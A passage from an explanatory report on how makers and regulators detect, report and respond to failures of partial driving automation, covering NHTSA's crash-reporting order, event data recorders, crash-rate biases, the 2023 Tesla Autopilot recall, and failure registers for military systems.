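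A maker has five days to report a crash after it receives "notice" of it. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the deadline applies even if the maker has not verified the facts. A late or false report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the deadline starts only when the maker hears of the crash, and the order does not require it to build a system for finding out.

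Makers can also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether a system failed near the limits of the conditions it was designed for or well within them. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but redacted details. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with redacted federal records. Neither headline specifies which of Tesla's two systems was on.

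### How a maker finds out

Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the one in Philadelphia about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars send data to the company, but the data did not include whether an airbag had gone off, because Ford had not designed the data service to detect crashes.

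NTSB found that the number of crashes reported varied widely between companies. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Yet among a group of carmakers that excludes Tesla and accounts for 80% of US passenger vehicles, more than half of the 2023 models could both steer and control their speed. Tesla's drivers may use the automation more, and its systems may crash more often, but NTSB thinks differences between the systems can't alone explain so large a gap. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported through alerts from its cars, whereas most carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes.

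Tesla also does not learn of some crashes involving its cars. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its investigation of Autopilot, explains that a car can send an alert only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly received data only on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found crashes that happened while Autopilot was on and that the cars had not reported to Tesla.

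In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker automatically of any crash that the order covers. Sixteen carmakers already offer automatic crash notification on at least some US models, and European law has required it in new models since 2018.

### What the car records

A manufacturer that learns of a crash needs data to reconstruct it. In the San Antonio crash, Ford's BlueCruise module recorded nothing, and investigators could not establish why. In the Philadelphia crash, it recorded only two seconds. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

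Ford had recorded these data voluntarily. Almost all new US cars contain an event data recorder, a device that stores speed and similar measurements around a crash, and a federal rule specifies what it must store. A 2024 amendment lengthened the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 but still did not require the recorder to store whether partial automation was on. NTSB first asked for such data in 2017. NHTSA had planned to propose adding them but dropped the plan in 2025.

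Europe requires more. According to the NTSB, recorders there must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule has applied to new EU models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. It doesn't mention partial automation, but it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which together make up a Level 2 system.

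The NTSB wants recorders in US vehicles to store whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any faults in the system. A manufacturer that wants to learn about brittleness should also keep the software version, what the sensors detected, and a measure of visibility. Most of this data is a short list of numbers, though drivers may reasonably object to a car that stores pictures of them.

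### How missing reports and miles distort a crash rate

Suppose two makers' systems each have 200 crashes in 100 million miles, or 2 per million. One maker's cars alert it to 160 of the crashes, and the other hears of 20 through insurance claims. Their reported rates are 1.6 and 0.2 per million miles, so the second system looks eight times as safe although the two are identical. In general, if a maker hears of a share *a* of its crashes and counts a share *b* of its miles, then

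reported rate = true rate × *a*/*b*.

The same error can make a system look safer than it is when compared with ordinary drivers. US drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, and NHTSA found that an airbag goes off in 18% of the crashes that police record. Suppose a system is as safe as those drivers, but its maker learns only of crashes in which an airbag goes off. The system would appear to have about 34 crashes per 100 million miles, or 82% fewer than the drivers. Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles per deployment of an airbag or similar device, so a fair comparison must count only crashes with such a deployment for other drivers.

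The order collects reports of crashes but not the miles driven with the system on, which NTSB also asked for in 2017. Without the mileage, readers can't tell whether a rise in crashes means a higher crash rate. If crashes rise from 40 one year to 60 the next while use stays at 20 million miles, the rate rises from 2 per million miles to 3, but if use triples to 60 million miles, the rate falls to 1. Nobody can therefore use the public database alone to rank carmakers by safety. When NHTSA investigated Autopilot, it looked at the circumstances of each crash and did not try to rank carmakers this way.

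### Working out the cause

NHTSA reviewed and categorized 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use during or shortly before the crash.

| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 22% |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 15% |
| The driver accidentally cancelled the automatic steering | 111 | 12% |
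| The car was using Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 8% |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 17% |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on | 81 | 8% |
| The evidence was not enough to decide | 131 | 14% |
| Other | 37 | 4% |

Autopilot was not to blame for at least a quarter of the 956 crashes. The detailed data also strengthened the case against Autopilot. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged, so the requirements were too weak.

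In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas. The first reports pointed to the automation, but NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Without a record of the pedal, people could have kept blaming the software.

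But an override shows only who was controlling the speed, and investigators still need to find out why the driver overrode the system. A driver may mistake the accelerator for the brake, or may expect the car to stop anyway, as the driver in Key Largo did. In the 111 crashes in the table where drivers accidentally cancelled the automated steering, the driver's action and the car's design both contributed. The driver turned the wheel enough to switch off the automated steering, but the cruise control stayed on and the car drifted out of its lane. NHTSA is also investigating the Katy crash.

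Sometimes the evidence indicates that the design was not at fault. A 2023 petition alleged that features such as one-pedal driving made Tesla drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA found very few relevant incidents and that data showed the cars had responded as intended.

After classifying one crash, the maker should search its records for similar ones, which requires consistent labels. During NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Labels have been unreliable across the industry too. NHTSA found that in earlier reports makers had filed some Level 2 systems as higher-level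 automation and some higher-level systems as Level 2. A company can test its own labelling by having staff label 50 known glare crashes mixed with others, then counting how many of the 50 a search for "glare" returns.

### From a warning to withdrawal

Possible responses range from messaging drivers to taking the system off the road. The triggers in this table are suggestions and are not legally binding.

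| Response | Who can impose it in the United States | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The maker | Drivers can see the condition and have time to avoid it |
| Narrower envelope, such as no use in fog | The maker, by software update; NHTSA, through a recall | Failures cluster in a condition that the car can detect |
| Speed cap | The same | Drivers have too little time at the current speed |
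| Recall | The maker; NHTSA can order one after finding a defect | The design creates an unreasonable risk, whether or not drivers also make mistakes |
| Withdrawal | The maker; NHTSA, if a recall has no adequate repair; a state, for robotaxis that need its permit | Serious failures continue and nobody can confine them to particular conditions |

A recall is a legal category, and the repair can be as minor as a larger on-screen warning. The NTSB can recommend any of these measures but cannot order them.

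Minor faults may not need a recall. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an inquiry into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which moves a car without a driver in it, after Tesla issued updates that improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. This response was proportionate because the damage was minor, with no major crash, airbag deployment or tow in any of the reported incidents.

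Makers should write their triggers before release, because afterwards they will have customers and revenue to protect. Suppose the maker of Wayfarer, an invented system for delivery vans, has staff review recordings of 300 night-time encounters with pedestrians each month. The system missed 1% of pedestrians in tests on dry, lit streets, so the staff should expect about three misses a month. If the true rate is still 1%, eight or more misses will occur in only about one month in 84. Eight misses in a month would therefore be a sensible trigger for stopping use at night while engineers investigate. A single death in a silent failure should trigger the same response at once, because a statistical pattern would emerge only after more deaths.

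Imposing a temporary limit should take less evidence than lifting it. If a fault caused one crash in 5 million miles, then by the rule of three the maker needs 15 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate has fallen. If it hears of only half its crashes, it needs 30 million. Test drivers can't cover that distance, so the maker would have to repeat the failure in staged tests, release the repair to a small part of the fleet and then expand the release. If the fault appears only in low sun, only miles driven in low sun count toward the total.

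### The Autopilot recall of 2023

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, about 2.03 million vehicles. NHTSA had investigated and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. In its closing summary, NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Tesla accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

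The repair was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that they have cancelled the steering | An optional setting that switches off steering and cruise control together |
| Autopilot runs off the highway | Stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring in the first moments |
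| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated warnings |
| Alerts are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

All five changes concern the driver. None of them prevents Autopilot from running on roads outside its intended envelope.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes the inquiry the agency opened on 25 April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. By then it had found 20 crashes in cars with the update. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In cars already on the road, the setting that switches off automatic steering and cruise control together was off by default, and a driver could change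 it while driving. Tesla had since changed the extra monitoring after activation, and had released separate updates for related crashes without including them in the recall.

These are good reasons for doubt, but the 20 crashes alone do not show that the repair failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types from August 2022 to August 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. The drop looks large, but the comparison is also unreliable because the later count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and some owners may have switched from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update.

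More than two and a half years later, the agency has announced no conclusion, and the inquiry appears to still be open. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled. That is a high rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether the update prevents crashes.

The same question has arisen for driverless cars. In November 2026 CBT News reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into a software repair meant to stop Waymo's cars from breaking the rules around school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the maker to state, when it files a recall, which crashes the repair should reduce, by how much, and when it will publish the result.

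### Military and intelligence systems

Military and intelligence organisations must go through the same cycle, but outsiders can see very little of it. They have no public equivalent of NHTSA's database. The Navy took a year to publish its investigation of the Gettysburg. The Pentagon has removed its public test reports, and its evaluation of Maven's integration is classified.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an army that admits its detector fails in snow tells the enemy when to move. Carmakers don't face this risk when they warn drivers that their cameras fail in fog. But allied crews and other units with the same equipment need the information as much as drivers do. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment was failing, and the software fault that caused this affected ships across the fleet.

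Oversight of military systems is also less independent. NHTSA can force Tesla to recall its cars, but the Pentagon buys, tests, uses and restricts its own weapons. A commander who needs a system for an operation the next day is badly placed to decide whether to withdraw it. A safety officer outside the operation should therefore also be able to suspend a mode or narrow the conditions in which the system may be used, and commanders should be able to appeal when the restriction would lead to deaths.

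A classified register of failures could provide much of what the crash-reporting order provides for cars. Each entry would be due within a fixed number of days of the incident and would give the software version, the mode, the conditions, and what the operators saw and did. Every unit with the same system would have access. The register should include near misses, because shootdowns are too rare to learn from alone. Crews will report near misses only if an honest report does not normally lead to punishment. The department could publish yearly totals without revealing the conditions in which systems fail.

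In intelligence agencies, a wrong label can also spread through many reports before anyone discovers it. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that a second informant on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons plants was a fabricator. His claims still appeared in the October estimate, because nobody had connected the warning to the reports that relied on him. An agency that finds a fault in a detector needs a list of every report that used the detector's output, so that it can send the correction to the people who read those reports.
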